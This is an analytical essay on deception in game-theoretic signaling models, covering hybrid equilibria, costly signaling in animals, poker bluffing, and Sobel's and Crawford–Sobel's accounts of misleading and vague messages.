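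The fractions look odd because only a narrow range of values works. Signal 1 misleads about an amphibious female only if terrestrial females are more than twice as likely as amphibious females to send it. If they are more than four times as likely, the male goes to dry land instead and the equilibrium breaks down. Here they are 3.5 times as likely.

Fallis and Lewis argue that the misleading signal is there for a reason, because it belongs to an equilibrium strategy that gives females the highest payoff in the game, 10, compared with an average of 4.7 for telling the male everything. But the original equilibrium, in which terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, gives the same payoffs, 10 for females and 8.7 for males. An amphibious female who never sent signal 1 would still get 10. The payoffs explain why females hide their types, but not why any female sends the misleading signal.

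Fallis and Lewis apply a tougher standard to the amphibious females who pass for terrestrial in their smaller game. Because those females would get a higher payoff by saying nothing, Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading signal might be an accident. If a better alternative makes a signal look accidental, an equally good alternative should at least raise the question of whether the signal is accidental.

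They concede that the misleading signal becomes neither more nor less common under the replicator dynamics. The equilibrium is only neutrally stable, so females can drift among all the ways of dividing signals 1 and 2 that keep males going to the beach. Fallis and Lewis reply that many of these divisions contain a misleading signal. They are right: if every such division were equally likely, some signal would mislead in 4/9 of them. A drifting population could easily spend a long time among those divisions, but it could just as easily leave them.

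### Hybrid equilibria

In another kind of mixed equilibrium, selection does keep the rate of bluffing stable. Suppose that 20% of senders are high-quality and 80% are low-quality. A receiver gains 1 by accepting a high-quality sender, loses 1 by accepting a low-quality one, and gets 0 by rejecting either. Any sender gains 1 if accepted. Sending a signal reduces a high-quality sender's payoff by 0.1 and a low-quality sender's by 0.3. The sender could be a peacock growing a showy tail or a job applicant paying for a degree.

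Without signals, receivers reject every sender, because accepting at random would lose them 0.6 on average. If only high-quality senders signaled, receivers would accept everyone who signaled, and a low-quality sender could then gain 0.7 by signaling too. So honest signaling isn't an equilibrium. Universal signaling isn't one either, since receivers would reject everyone and the signal would be wasted.

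The solution in between is a hybrid equilibrium, in which both sides mix:

- All high-quality senders signal, and so do a quarter of the low-quality ones. That makes 20% and 20% of the population, so a receiver who accepts a signaler breaks even and is willing to accept some and reject others.
- Receivers accept 30% of signalers. A low-quality sender who signals then gains 0.3 on average and pays 0.3, so it is willing to signal sometimes and not at other times.

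High-quality senders strictly prefer to signal, because they gain 0.3 and lose only 0.1. Receivers reject every sender who doesn't signal, since all such senders are low-quality.

When a low-quality sender signals, the probability that it is of low quality falls from 80% to 50%. With only two states, the choice of accuracy measure doesn't matter, because the false state must gain whatever probability the true one loses. Shea and colleagues, who dismissed the beach signal as mere withholding, accept one example of this kind as real deception. According to Fallis and Lewis, the probability of the true state in that example falls from 3/4 to 1/2. By the proof above, only a mixing sender can cause such a fall in a two-state game without noise.

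| Arrangement | High-quality sender | Low-quality sender | Receiver | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody signals | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Hybrid | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only high-quality senders signal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

The low-quality senders in the table gain nothing from bluffing. A bluff succeeds 30% of the time and gains 0.7, and it fails 70% of the time and loses 0.3, so the average payoff is zero. The same holds wherever a sender mixes honest and misleading signals in the same state. Receivers also gain nothing from listening. Only the high-quality senders gain, and they do much worse than they would if nobody bluffed.

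Bluffing continues in this game because a change in its frequency alters how receivers respond, whereas in the game with three signals, a change in how often females send the misleading one has no consequences. If bluffing becomes rarer than one in four, receivers benefit from accepting signalers and accept more of them. Once they accept more than 30%, bluffing becomes advantageous and more common. When it passes one in four, accepting signalers harms receivers on average, so they accept fewer, and bluffing stops being advantageous. The population circles around the equilibrium, and bluffers do better than honest low-quality senders for part of each cycle and worse for the rest.

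Each side's mixture depends on the other side's payoffs, so doubling the cost of the signal for low-quality senders, from 0.3 to 0.6, would not reduce bluffing. A quarter of them would still signal, because that fraction keeps receivers undecided, but receivers would accept 60% of signalers instead of 30%. As the cost approaches zero, receivers accept almost nobody, and the hybrid equilibrium merges with the one where the signal is useless.

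### How stable are hybrid equilibria?

Biologists became interested in these equilibria because of problems with the handicap principle, the idea that signals stay honest because they are costly. In 1997, Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found that keeping signals honest can require costs so high that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved (Quanta Magazine, 2013). Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed partial honesty as a solution in 2013. Quanta calls their equilibrium evolutionarily stable, but that term is technically too strong because both sides play mixed strategies.

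Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, worked out what kind of stability a hybrid equilibrium has. He used Michael Spence's model of education, in which a degree doesn't make workers more productive but costs able workers less. In Wagner's version, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1, and able workers pay half price for a degree. If the full price is between 1 and 2, only able workers buy degrees. If it is below 1, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which all the able workers and some of the others buy degrees. For example, if half the workers are able and half of the rest also buy degrees, a less able worker's degree lowers the employer's probability that the worker is less able from 1/2 to 1/3.

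Wagner proved that this equilibrium is neutrally stable under the replicator dynamics. Populations that start near it quickly settle into closed loops around it, neither approaching it nor moving away. Under the best-response dynamics, where a few individuals at a time switch to whatever currently works best, populations spiral in and reach it. A small change to the replicator equation can turn the loops into inward or outward spirals, and adding a little mutation turns them inward.

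Static neutral stability is more fragile. Suppose individuals in the game with the 0.1 and 0.3 costs sometimes send and sometimes receive. A mutant that both bluffs more and accepts more than the natives gets the same payoff against them as they get against each other. When mutants meet, one gains 1 and the other loses 1 from each extra successful bluff, so they gain nothing overall and cannot spread. But if a successful bluffer gained more than the receiver lost, the mutants would benefit from fooling each other and would invade. This problem does not arise for peacocks and peahens, because no individual plays both roles.

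In Wagner's numerical work, more of a population's starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium, or to loops around it, than to the honest equilibrium, even when workers could choose between a cheap degree and an expensive one. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) reports the same result for the Sir Philip Sidney game, a standard model of begging. A child is needy or healthy and can beg, which lowers its own chance of survival. Its parent, who cannot see the child's condition, decides whether to give up some food. The parent cares somewhat about the child's survival because they share some genes.

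The conditions for a hybrid equilibrium in this game match those in the example with the 0.1 and 0.3 costs. The parent must want to feed a needy child but not a healthy one, begging must reduce fitness too little to deter healthy children, and a parent with no information about the child's need must prefer to keep the food. Healthy children then beg some of the time, and parents feed some of the children that beg.

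Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest begging was an equilibrium, started 1,000 random populations in each, and followed them for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting populations became honest. They then simulated versions with a hybrid equilibrium, and populations were significantly more likely to reach it than they had been to reach the honest one. When they gave children one signal that lowered fitness a little and another that lowered it a lot, so that both outcomes were possible in one game, partial honesty evolved far more often than full honesty. Partial honesty evolved most often when the signal lowered fitness only a little, but less often when the reduction was extremely small, because the hybrid equilibrium then lies too close to the one in which parents never give anything.

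These models treat populations as infinite, so chance plays no part in them after the start. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual agents instead. The simulated populations moved toward hybrid equilibria but then fluctuated around them, often drastically. Biologists who sampled such a species once might find almost universal honesty or widespread bluffing, neither of them close to the equilibrium. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton suggest that these fluctuations could help researchers recognize hybrid equilibria in nature.

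In a laboratory experiment, *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) had people play a signaling game in which signals cost too little to align the two sides' interests. The theory predicts that signals in such a game will be partly informative. The subjects did learn to communicate, and the published version, *Communication without common interest*, reports that partial communication can occur even when interests do not coincide. A later experimental paper, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, points out that the comparison group had fully aligned interests, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of signal costs. The results therefore support the prediction that signals still carry some information under conflicting interests more than they support the particular mechanism.

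### Cheaters with cheaper signals

In both mixed cases the deceiver does no better than it would without the misleading signal. Finding a sender that strictly gains requires going back to strict equilibria and looking at what the receiver wants to know.

Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, argued that signals need only be honest "on average". They showed formally that if signalers use several strategies at equilibrium, the handicap principle can't rule out dishonesty, and they concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. The previous example becomes a simple game in the same spirit if a minority of low-quality senders can signal with little loss of fitness.

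| Sender | Share | Cost of signal | Payoff if it signals and the receiver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 20% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Low quality, cheap signal | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Low quality, expensive signal | 70% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

High-quality senders always signal, and so do the cheaters, the low-quality senders who lose little by signaling. The other low-quality senders never signal, and receivers accept everyone who signals. Two thirds of signalers are then high-quality, so a receiver gains 1/3 on average by accepting one. It would lose 1 by accepting anyone else. Every sender would also lose by switching, so the equilibrium is strict and therefore evolutionarily stable.

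When a cheater signals, the receiver's estimate of the probability that the cheater is low quality drops from 80% to 1/3. The receiver, though perfectly adapted, accepts the cheater and loses 1, while the cheater gets 0.7 instead of 0. Receivers still gain 0.1 per encounter on average by responding to the signal, and would get nothing if they ignored it.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the signal raises the probability of the exact state, "low quality with a cheap signal", from 10% to 1/3. The receiver becomes more accurate about which of the three kinds of sender it faces but much less accurate about quality. Its Brier score improves from 1.34 to 0.89 when calculated over the three kinds of sender, and worsens from 0.08 to 0.89 when calculated over the two quality levels.

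The right count is two states, because whatever the receiver does, its payoff depends on the sender's quality and not on the sender's signaling cost. The receiver is in the same situation as if one in eight low-quality senders bluffed at random, which everyone would describe with two states. Whether the signal misleads should not depend on whether the modeler lists the sender's costs as part of the state.

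Merging states could make misleading signals too easy to find, since a clever enough grouping will turn almost any withholding of information into a false impression. In Skyrms's game, for instance, the beach signal from an amphibious female lowers the probability that water is the male's best choice from 2/3 to 1/2. A reasonable restriction is to merge two states only when each of the receiver's acts gives it the same payoff in both. The two kinds of low-quality sender pass this test. Amphibious and aquatic females fail it, because the male gets 8 by taking an amphibious female to the beach and nothing by taking an aquatic one there. The firefly case also fails, because finding nobody at the end of a flight is a very different outcome from finding a predator. So Fallis and Lewis can keep their verdicts on the amphibious female and the firefly, but they would still have to accept that the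 signal in the low-quality sender case misleads.

A more serious objection is that the 10% may not stay at 10%. Cheaters earn 0.7 and other low-quality senders earn 0, so if the ability to cheat were inherited, cheaters would multiply. Once they were as common as high-quality senders, receivers would no longer gain by accepting every signaler. Receivers would start rejecting some, and the game would become the hybrid one, where bluffing brings no advantage. The strict equilibrium therefore depends on something outside the game that keeps cheaters scarce, such as luck, age or health.

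Stable cheating also requires that cheaters lose little from the signal, both in producing it and in what others do to them when they check it. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues stress in *Honest signalling made simple* that a signal stays honest because of what a cheater would lose, even if honest signalers lose almost nothing. Their example is the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, whose broken facial markings indicate fighting ability. The markings probably take few resources to grow, but weak wasps that have them suffer more aggression from other wasps.

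Mantis shrimp (stomatopods) seem to meet both requirements. These crustaceans fight over cavities in shallow tropical water and often threaten opponents by spreading their striking limbs. According to a University of Rochester (1995) press release, the biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of confrontations between *Gonodactylus bredini* in Panama and found that both the strongest and the weakest animals threatened. They relied on threats most just after molting, when their new skeleton was still soft and an opponent could easily have killed them, and the threats often worked.

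Biologists had long reasoned that bluffing on this scale would destroy the signal, because weak animals would threaten so often that no animal would take threats seriously. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons built a game-theoretic model in which some animals bluff successfully and the system stays stable. Molting also offers a plausible answer to the objection that cheaters would multiply. Every stomatopod goes through a soft-shelled phase, so successful bluffing doesn't produce a growing class of soft-shelled animals.

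Some bluffing can also persist in other models of animal conflict, though they differ in how readily it evolves. In the model in *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006), signalers deceive at a nontrivial rate and listeners never completely stop believing them. In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) notes that some earlier simulations of aggressive signaling produced many different mixtures of honest and dishonest individuals, while others produced none. He traced the disagreement to modeling assumptions, and in his own simulations the outcome depended on the payoffs and the population's starting composition.

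## If the receiver already discounts the signal, is anyone deceived?

When bluffing persists at equilibrium, receivers already allow for it. They may accept only 30% of signalers, for example, or accept them all because two thirds are genuine. One could therefore object that stable bluffing isn't deception, because receivers who give a signal exactly the weight it deserves have no false belief to exploit.

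### The objection

Skyrms raises this point himself about the *Photuris* females that lure *Photinus* males. In a passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, he writes that at equilibrium the flash "raises the probability of both kinds of partner, but leaves the ratio unchanged." He says that anyone who reads the flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal" can regard it as true.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, which Davis posted before his comment on Martínez, gives a numerical version of the story. A male explores an area that may contain a mate, a predator or nothing of interest.

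| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, when mimicry is new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once males have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first mimics mislead males, but Davis describes the mimicry as "priced in" once males have adapted to it. The same flash then doubles the probability that a predator is present, so even a male who flies to his death is better informed after seeing it than he was before.

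One reader commented that for any supposed deception we can describe a language in which everybody is honest. In that language, the flash means "time to mate" when one species gives it and "I would like to eat you" when the other does, and neither species breaks its own rules. Davis compares this to a question raised by an executive in *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers, who wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows the speaker is lying.

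Some economists have built the same idea into their definitions. According to Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani define deception as creating and exploiting false beliefs, and count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the equilibrium strategies. On that definition, deception never occurs at equilibrium, whatever happens to the receiver.

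The executive has a good case when everyone exaggerates to the same degree. Suppose every referee calls an average student good, a good student excellent, and an excellent student the best in years. A reader who knows the custom can work out exactly how good the student is. Sobel calls such claims lies, because they are false by the accepted meaning of the words, but not deceptive, because the reader ends up with accurate beliefs.

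The translation works because each phrase still comes from only one kind of student. But the firefly's flash comes from two kinds of sender, and a male can't learn from experience which kind he is looking at, so he can only adjust for how common each kind is.

### What calibration guarantees

This adjustment does protect the receiver on average. Let $\sigma(M\mid s)$ be the chance that the sender sends signal $M$ in state $s$, and $P(M)$ the overall frequency of that signal. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated receiver who sees $M$ multiplies the probability of $s$ by $\sigma(M\mid s)/P(M)$. The true state therefore becomes less probable whenever the sender uses the signal less often in that state than overall. Now take the logarithm of this change and average it over the signals sent in state $s$:

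$$\sum_M \sigma(M\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{P(s\mid M)}{P(s)}=\sum_M \sigma(M\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{\sigma(M\mid s)}{P(M)}\ \ge\ 0$$

The expression on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the sender's distribution over signals in state $s$ with its overall distribution over signals.

The divergence can't be negative because $\ln x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$. With $x=P(M)/\sigma(M\mid s)$, the average of $\ln x$ is at most the sum of $P(M)$ over the signals sent in $s$, minus 1. That sum can't exceed 1, so the average is zero or less. The divergence is this average with its sign reversed, apart from the base of the logarithm.

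In Fallis and Lewis's example of a misleading signal at equilibrium, amphibious females send signal 1 with probability 2/9 and signal 2 with probability 7/9, and each signal makes up a third of all signals. Signal 1 multiplies the probability of "amphibious" by 2/3, a loss of 0.585 bits. Signal 2 multiplies it by 7/3, a gain of 1.222 bits. The average is a gain of about 0.82 bits (2/9 × −0.585 + 7/9 × 1.222).

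So the signals sent in a given state cannot all lower the probability of that state. We can also show this without logarithms. If every signal sent in a state were rarer there than overall, the probabilities of sending them in that state would add up to less than one, which is impossible. Fallis and Lewis note that signal 2 doesn't mislead when an amphibious female sends it, so their example doesn't show the universal deception that Skyrms wanted. No example could, as long as misleading means lowering the probability of the true state and the receiver is calibrated.

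The Brier score gives a slightly weaker guarantee. In the earlier variation where only 1/7 of females are terrestrial, a terrestrial female always gives the beach signal, and the signal always worsens the male's Brier score. But the average over all kinds of female can't get worse. Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score is on average best for probabilities that match the real frequencies, so a calibrated receiver does at least as well on average by updating as by keeping its old probabilities. Universal deception is therefore impossible on this measure as well.

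The proof limits how much senders can mislead in total, but not how often they can do it. In the hybrid equilibrium, low-quality senders bluff just often enough to keep receivers undecided. If 45% of senders are high-quality instead of 20%, low-quality senders must bluff about 82% of the time to make a signaler equally likely to be of either quality. Each bluff lowers the receiver's probability of low quality only from 55% to 50%, while each honest low-quality sender raises it to 100%, which outweighs the bluffs on average.

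### A single encounter

The guarantee holds only on average. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the male's probabilities move away from the truth, and it doesn't help him in that encounter that they usually move toward it.

The average can also hide senders who mislead every time. In the strict equilibrium with cheaters, one in eight low-quality senders can signal at low cost and always does. The other seven never signal, which reveals their low quality. The average gain in the low-quality state comes entirely from these seven, while every signal from a cheater leads the receiver to underestimate the probability of low quality.

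One of the comments on Davis's post makes the same point about people. Suppose that 98% of people tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the remaining 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. The probability that the stranger is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, so in one sense even a liar's answer moves you toward the truth. But the probability that the stranger is evil at all falls from 51% to about 4%, which is what the liar wanted.

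Another reader replied that calling 2% of people liars assumes that words have a meaning apart from how people use them, which the model leaves out. But the example works without the word "liar" if 2% of people are evil and give the same answer as good people. The calculation is the same, and you are still badly wrong about what you wanted to know.

Another comment on the same post describes a sharper case. A seeker wants to find an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and asks a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and the rest want to hinder, and everyone knows these proportions. If the object is in the north, a hostile witness says "south". The seeker then gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and walks south.

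The probability of the true direction has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so the logarithmic score improves. The Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89, because most of the remaining probability is now on the direction that leads directly away from the object. Suppose the seeker gets 1 for walking toward the object, 0 for walking away and 1/2 for walking at a right angle to it. Following the witness then earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for ignoring the advice, so a well-adapted seeker keeps following it. Each kind of witness would also do worse by pointing in any other direction. The equilibrium is therefore strict, even though one seeker in three walks directly away from the object.

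Discounting also hurts honest senders. In Davis's firefly example, mimicry lowers a male's confidence that a signal comes from a real mate from certainty to 2/3. A reader who replied to Davis's comment on Martínez writes that receivers in these situations can tolerate being wrong some of the time, trust everyone less and lose much of the value of honest messages, or put effort into finding the cheats.

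Real receivers may not discount fully. Pisanski and Reby, in *An evolutionary arms race in deception*, report experiments on people who alter their voices to exaggerate their body size. Listeners correct their height estimates when they notice the exaggeration, but they miss it about half the time, so their judgments remain biased overall. If listeners who couldn't identify the exaggerators discounted fully, they would lower every estimate slightly, and their errors would cancel out. The remaining bias may mean that people don't make this correction, or only that exaggeration was more common in the experiments than in ordinary life.

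### Knowing the odds at the poker table

Poker is a good test of the objection because its players know that their opponents bluff. In a very simple version, the pot holds $10, and one player, the bettor, has a hand that is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. Only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet $10. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in $10.

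At equilibrium, she bets every winning hand and half of her losing ones, and he calls half of her bets. A third of her bets are bluffs, so when he calls, he wins $20 a third of the time and loses $10 otherwise, breaking even on average. When she bluffs, she wins $10 if he folds and loses $10 if he calls, so she also breaks even on average.

He may know all of this. When she bets with a losing hand, his probability that her hand is a losing one still falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and half the time he folds a hand that would have won. Calling more often wouldn't help him on average as long as she bluffs at this rate. If he made a habit of it, she could stop bluffing and collect more on her winning hands. Fallis and Lewis say in a footnote that deception should be possible at the poker table even if the receiver knows the sender is deceiving him.

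The opponent is also better informed on average than if she had never been able to bet. With a losing hand she checks half the time, which reveals her hand, and averaged over her checks and bluffs he gains about 0.2 bits of information. Yet his average winnings fall from $5 to $2.50, because she can now raise the stakes whenever she likes.

Her bluffs only break even, but they increase what she earns on her winning hands. If she never bluffed, he would fold whenever she bet, and she would average $5. Because she bluffs, he has to call half her bets, and her winning hands earn $15 on average instead of $10. This raises her overall average to $7.50. In the hybrid equilibrium, by contrast, bluffing hurts the senders who have something good to signal. The poker bluffs support Fallis and Lewis's view that a misleading signal can benefit its sender as part of a whole strategy, even if no single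 use of it does.

Davis, commenting on Martínez, says that no information can pass between players in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. That holds for cheap talk, because a sender would stop sending any signal that helped the receiver. A bet is different because it puts money at risk, and a player can't afford to bet every losing hand as if it were a winning one.

### What else could the sender have sent?

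If the bettor had checked, her opponent would have known that she had a losing hand. Sobel's definition of deception uses this kind of comparison, between the receiver's beliefs after a message and the beliefs that another available message would have produced. The receiver's prior beliefs have no special role in it.

Let $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ stand for the receiver's probabilities after message $m$, and let $\theta$ be the true state. The message $m$ is deceptive if there is another message $n$ such that

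$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho$$

where $p$ is at least 0 and less than 1, $\rho$ is a distribution that gives the true state no probability at all, and $\mu(\theta\mid n)$ is greater than 0. In other words, the beliefs after $m$ are the beliefs after $n$ diluted with pure error. In the poker game, a bet leaves the opponent with 1/3 of the beliefs that a check would have given him, plus 2/3 of a false certainty that she has a winning hand.

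Sobel's example has two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1 and randomizes between A and B in state 0, so the receiver can infer the state from A but not from B. When there are only two states, a message is deceptive if another message would have led the receiver to assign the truth a higher probability. Sending B in state 0 is therefore deceptive, even though the receiver's probabilities after B are correct given the sender's strategy.

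Because Sobel's definition compares messages with each other, a separating equilibrium contains no deception. The receiver always learns the state, so no other message could have informed it better. In a pooling equilibrium, the result depends on what the receiver would believe after an unused message. If it would believe the same thing after any message, the sender isn't responsible for its ignorance and doesn't deceive it. But suppose the ablest workers could prove their ability with an expensive degree and prefer to save the money. Sobel counts their silence as deceptive, even though it doesn't raise employers' opinion of them, because his definition doesn't require the deception to benefit the sender.

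Sobel considers measuring deception from the prior and finds two faults. A message can count as deceptive even when the receiver's beliefs don't depend on it, and the sender may be unable to avoid deceiving, though only outside equilibrium. The averaging proof shows why calibration rules out the second fault, at least when accuracy depends only on the probability of the true state. Under Sobel's own definition, a sender can always avoid deception by choosing the message that gives the truth the highest probability.

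In the mating games, his definition mostly supports Fallis and Lewis. Signal 1 from an amphibious female is deceptive, because signal 2 would have led the male to assign a much higher probability to the truth. The beach signal in Skyrms's equilibrium is not deceptive if there are only two signals, because an amphibious female's only alternative is the water signal, after which the male would rule out the truth completely.

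For the firefly, however, the definition gives a strange result. Suppose a *Photuris* female can only flash or stay dark, and a male who sees no flash concludes that nobody is there. Flashing to lure him to his death is then not deceptive, because staying dark would have made him certain of something false. Staying dark and letting him fly past is deceptive, because a flash would have alerted him to the possibility of a predator.

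Sobel separately calls a message damaging if it leaves the receiver worse off than another message would have, and the flash is clearly damaging. It would also count as deceptive if *Photuris* females had a flash of their own that *Photinus* males could recognize, because using that flash would have revealed the mimic. But it seems odd that whether she deceives her victim should depend on what other flashes she could have used.

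### What does the signal mean?

The other main reply to the objection denies that the signal means "one of those who send this". Davis asks what a child should conclude about the word "dog" if an adult who says it points to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. The word could mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", or "dog" with one lie in five, or even "tree" with four lies in five. The frequencies are the same in all three cases, so something else has to determine the meaning.

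Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, propose using common interest to decide whether a signal is false. They distinguish the information in a signal, which depends on everyone who sends it, from its propositional content, which can be true or false. The content is what the signal conveys in contexts where sender and receiver want the same thing. *Photinus* females and males want to find each other, so the flash means "I am a sexually receptive *Photinus* female", and a *Photuris* female who gives it is sending a falsehood.

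Skyrms and Barrett hold that the most common use of a signal doesn't settle its meaning. They point out that "Louis Vuitton" does not get its meaning from street vendors with plastic handbags, even if they account for most uses of the name. They also cite evidence that most alarm calls in some species are false. They think that reading such a call as "either a predator is here or I want your lunch" would make lying impossible in human conversation too, and erase a useful distinction.

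Skyrms had earlier wanted to define deception by information rather than false content. Fallis and Lewis also changed their approach in their 2021 paper. They grant that the victim of mimicry learns something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic, but they give a new account of propositional content to explain how the mimic misleads and deceives him anyway. They still hold that deception requires misleading, but whether a signal misleads no longer depends only on how it changes the probabilities.

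False content may not be enough to answer the objection, because a receiver can hear a falsehood without believing it. A market buyer who thinks there is a one in three chance that a watch is fake has already discounted the seller's claim that it's genuine. If the watch is fake, the seller has lied, but the buyer doesn't believe it is certainly genuine. Sobel's distinction between lying and deception applies here. The claim is a lie because its content is false, but whether it deceives depends on what the buyer believes after hearing it.

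Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, define a trait as deceptive if its function is to produce the same representation in the receiver as the thing it copies would, when that representation is false. They criticize game-theoretic accounts for leaving out what goes on inside the receiver, and therefore the possibility that the receiver misrepresents the world.

This gives a plausible answer for fireflies. A male probably has an internal state that real mates normally trigger and the mimic also triggers, rather than an estimate that a flash is 2/3 likely to come from a mate. Selection can make males more hesitant to act on this state without changing what it represents, so a male can discount the signal in his behavior and still be wrong about who is flashing. The answer is less convincing for a poker player who consciously assigns a probability of 1/3 to a bluff.

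Artiga and Paternotte also describe a case in which discounting helps the deceiver. If you know that someone distrusts you, you can tell them truthfully that a road is dangerous so that they conclude it is safe. This wouldn't work on a calibrated receiver, only on one who distrusts you too much, but it shows that deception doesn't need a false signal.

### Where the notions disagree

The claim that nobody is deceived at equilibrium requires a definition like that of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, which counts only miscalibrated beliefs as false. This definition is consistent, but it implies that a poker player who folds the winning hand to a bluff has not been deceived, which is hard to reconcile with how people talk about poker. The replies rely on three different notions of deception, which differ on whether a calibrated receiver is deceived.

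| Signal | Leaves the receiver further from the truth than before? | Further than another available signal would? | False by its content in contexts of common interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of reference that exaggerates as all others do | No | No | Yes, if the words keep their ordinary meaning |
| Firefly mimic's flash | No | No, unless she has a flash that would reveal her | Yes |
| Hostile witness's "south" | Yes by the Brier score, no by the logarithmic score | Yes | Yes |
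| Amphibious female's signal 1 | Yes | Yes | No such context |
| Poker bluff | Yes | Yes | No such context |

Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal doesn't determine what signals mean when its conditions don't hold, and they don't hold in poker, where the players' interests are completely opposed. Their notion of content best explains why the firefly is a deceiver, but it doesn't apply to bluffing, and the two comparisons of accuracy that explain bluffing don't count the firefly's flash as deceptive. Davis quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's suggestion that our judgments about deception, which are mostly based on human behavior, may not rest on a single concept.

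## Is a vague report deception?

Skyrms's beach signal leaves the male unsure which kind of female he is facing, and Skyrms's critics call this withholding information rather than deception. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced a standard economic model of such vagueness in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The sender in this model would like to exaggerate but ends up telling the truth in broad terms. Sobel later applied his own definition of deception to the model.

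### Why the sender is vague

Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk has different effects when interests coincide than when they conflict. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Crawford and Sobel developed their model to understand the cases in between.

Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give the example of a manager who knows how much a firm ought to invest and shareholders who want to invest that amount. The right amount, $\theta$, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The shareholders choose an investment $y$ and want it to match $\theta$. The manager likes running a large firm, so she wants the investment to be higher than $\theta$ by a bias $b$:

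$$U_R=-(y-\theta)^2,\qquad U_S=-(y-\theta-b)^2$$

Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual investment and the one it wants.

Exact figures can't stay credible in this game. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the right amount is 0.3. If the shareholders believed every figure, the manager would say 0.4, and if they learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.5. Crawford and Sobel showed that at equilibrium the manager in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the right amount. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

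Suppose the manager has two reports, "low" for amounts below some cut-off $t$ and "high" for amounts above it. After "low", the shareholders do best to invest the midpoint of the lower interval, $t/2$. After "high", they invest $(1+t)/2$. A manager whose amount is exactly $t$ must be indifferent between the two, because otherwise managers just on one side of the cut-off would gain by switching reports. She is indifferent when the amount she wants, $t+b$, lies halfway between the two investments:

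$$t+b=\frac12\left(\frac t2+\frac{1+t}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac12-2b$$

With a bias of 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the shareholders invest 0.15 or 0.65. A manager at the cut-off wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

The low report stays honest because the high report is vague. A manager whose amount is 0.2 would like 0.3, but saying "high" would get her 0.65, so she prefers to say "low" and get 0.15.

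With more reports, the same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$, so $N$ intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two reports, and a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven. Even with seven, the top report covers about a quarter of the range. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the manager can't communicate anything.

Both sides do better with the two reports than with babbling. The shareholders' expected loss is 0.031 instead of 0.083, and the manager's is 0.041 instead of 0.093. But the manager would do even better if the shareholders always knew the right amount, because her loss would then be only 0.01. Sobel notes that the manager's preference for fully informed shareholders holds in a broad class of these models.

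In this respect the manager differs from the females in Skyrms's game, who gain from the male's ignorance. The manager would prefer a policy of full disclosure if she could choose one in advance. She is vague because the shareholders would rightly disbelieve a precise figure.

### Can the vagueness last?

If the manager can send exactly two reports, the equilibrium is strict for practical purposes. Only a manager whose amount is exactly 0.3 could switch reports at no loss, and that amount has probability zero. The shareholders have a single best response to each report.

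The equilibrium also recovers from disturbances. Suppose the manager starts with a cut-off of $t$, the shareholders adapt to it, and she then adapts to them. Her new cut-off is $0.15+t/2$, which is half as far from the equilibrium cut-off of 0.3 as the old one. If she begins by saying "high" only above 0.5, her cut-off moves to 0.4, then 0.35, then 0.325.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* for messages with a natural order, such as grades. If neither side ever uses or reads a higher grade to mean a lower state, repeated adaptation leads to the equilibrium with the most intervals. This holds when there are enough messages and under a regularity condition that the manager's game satisfies.

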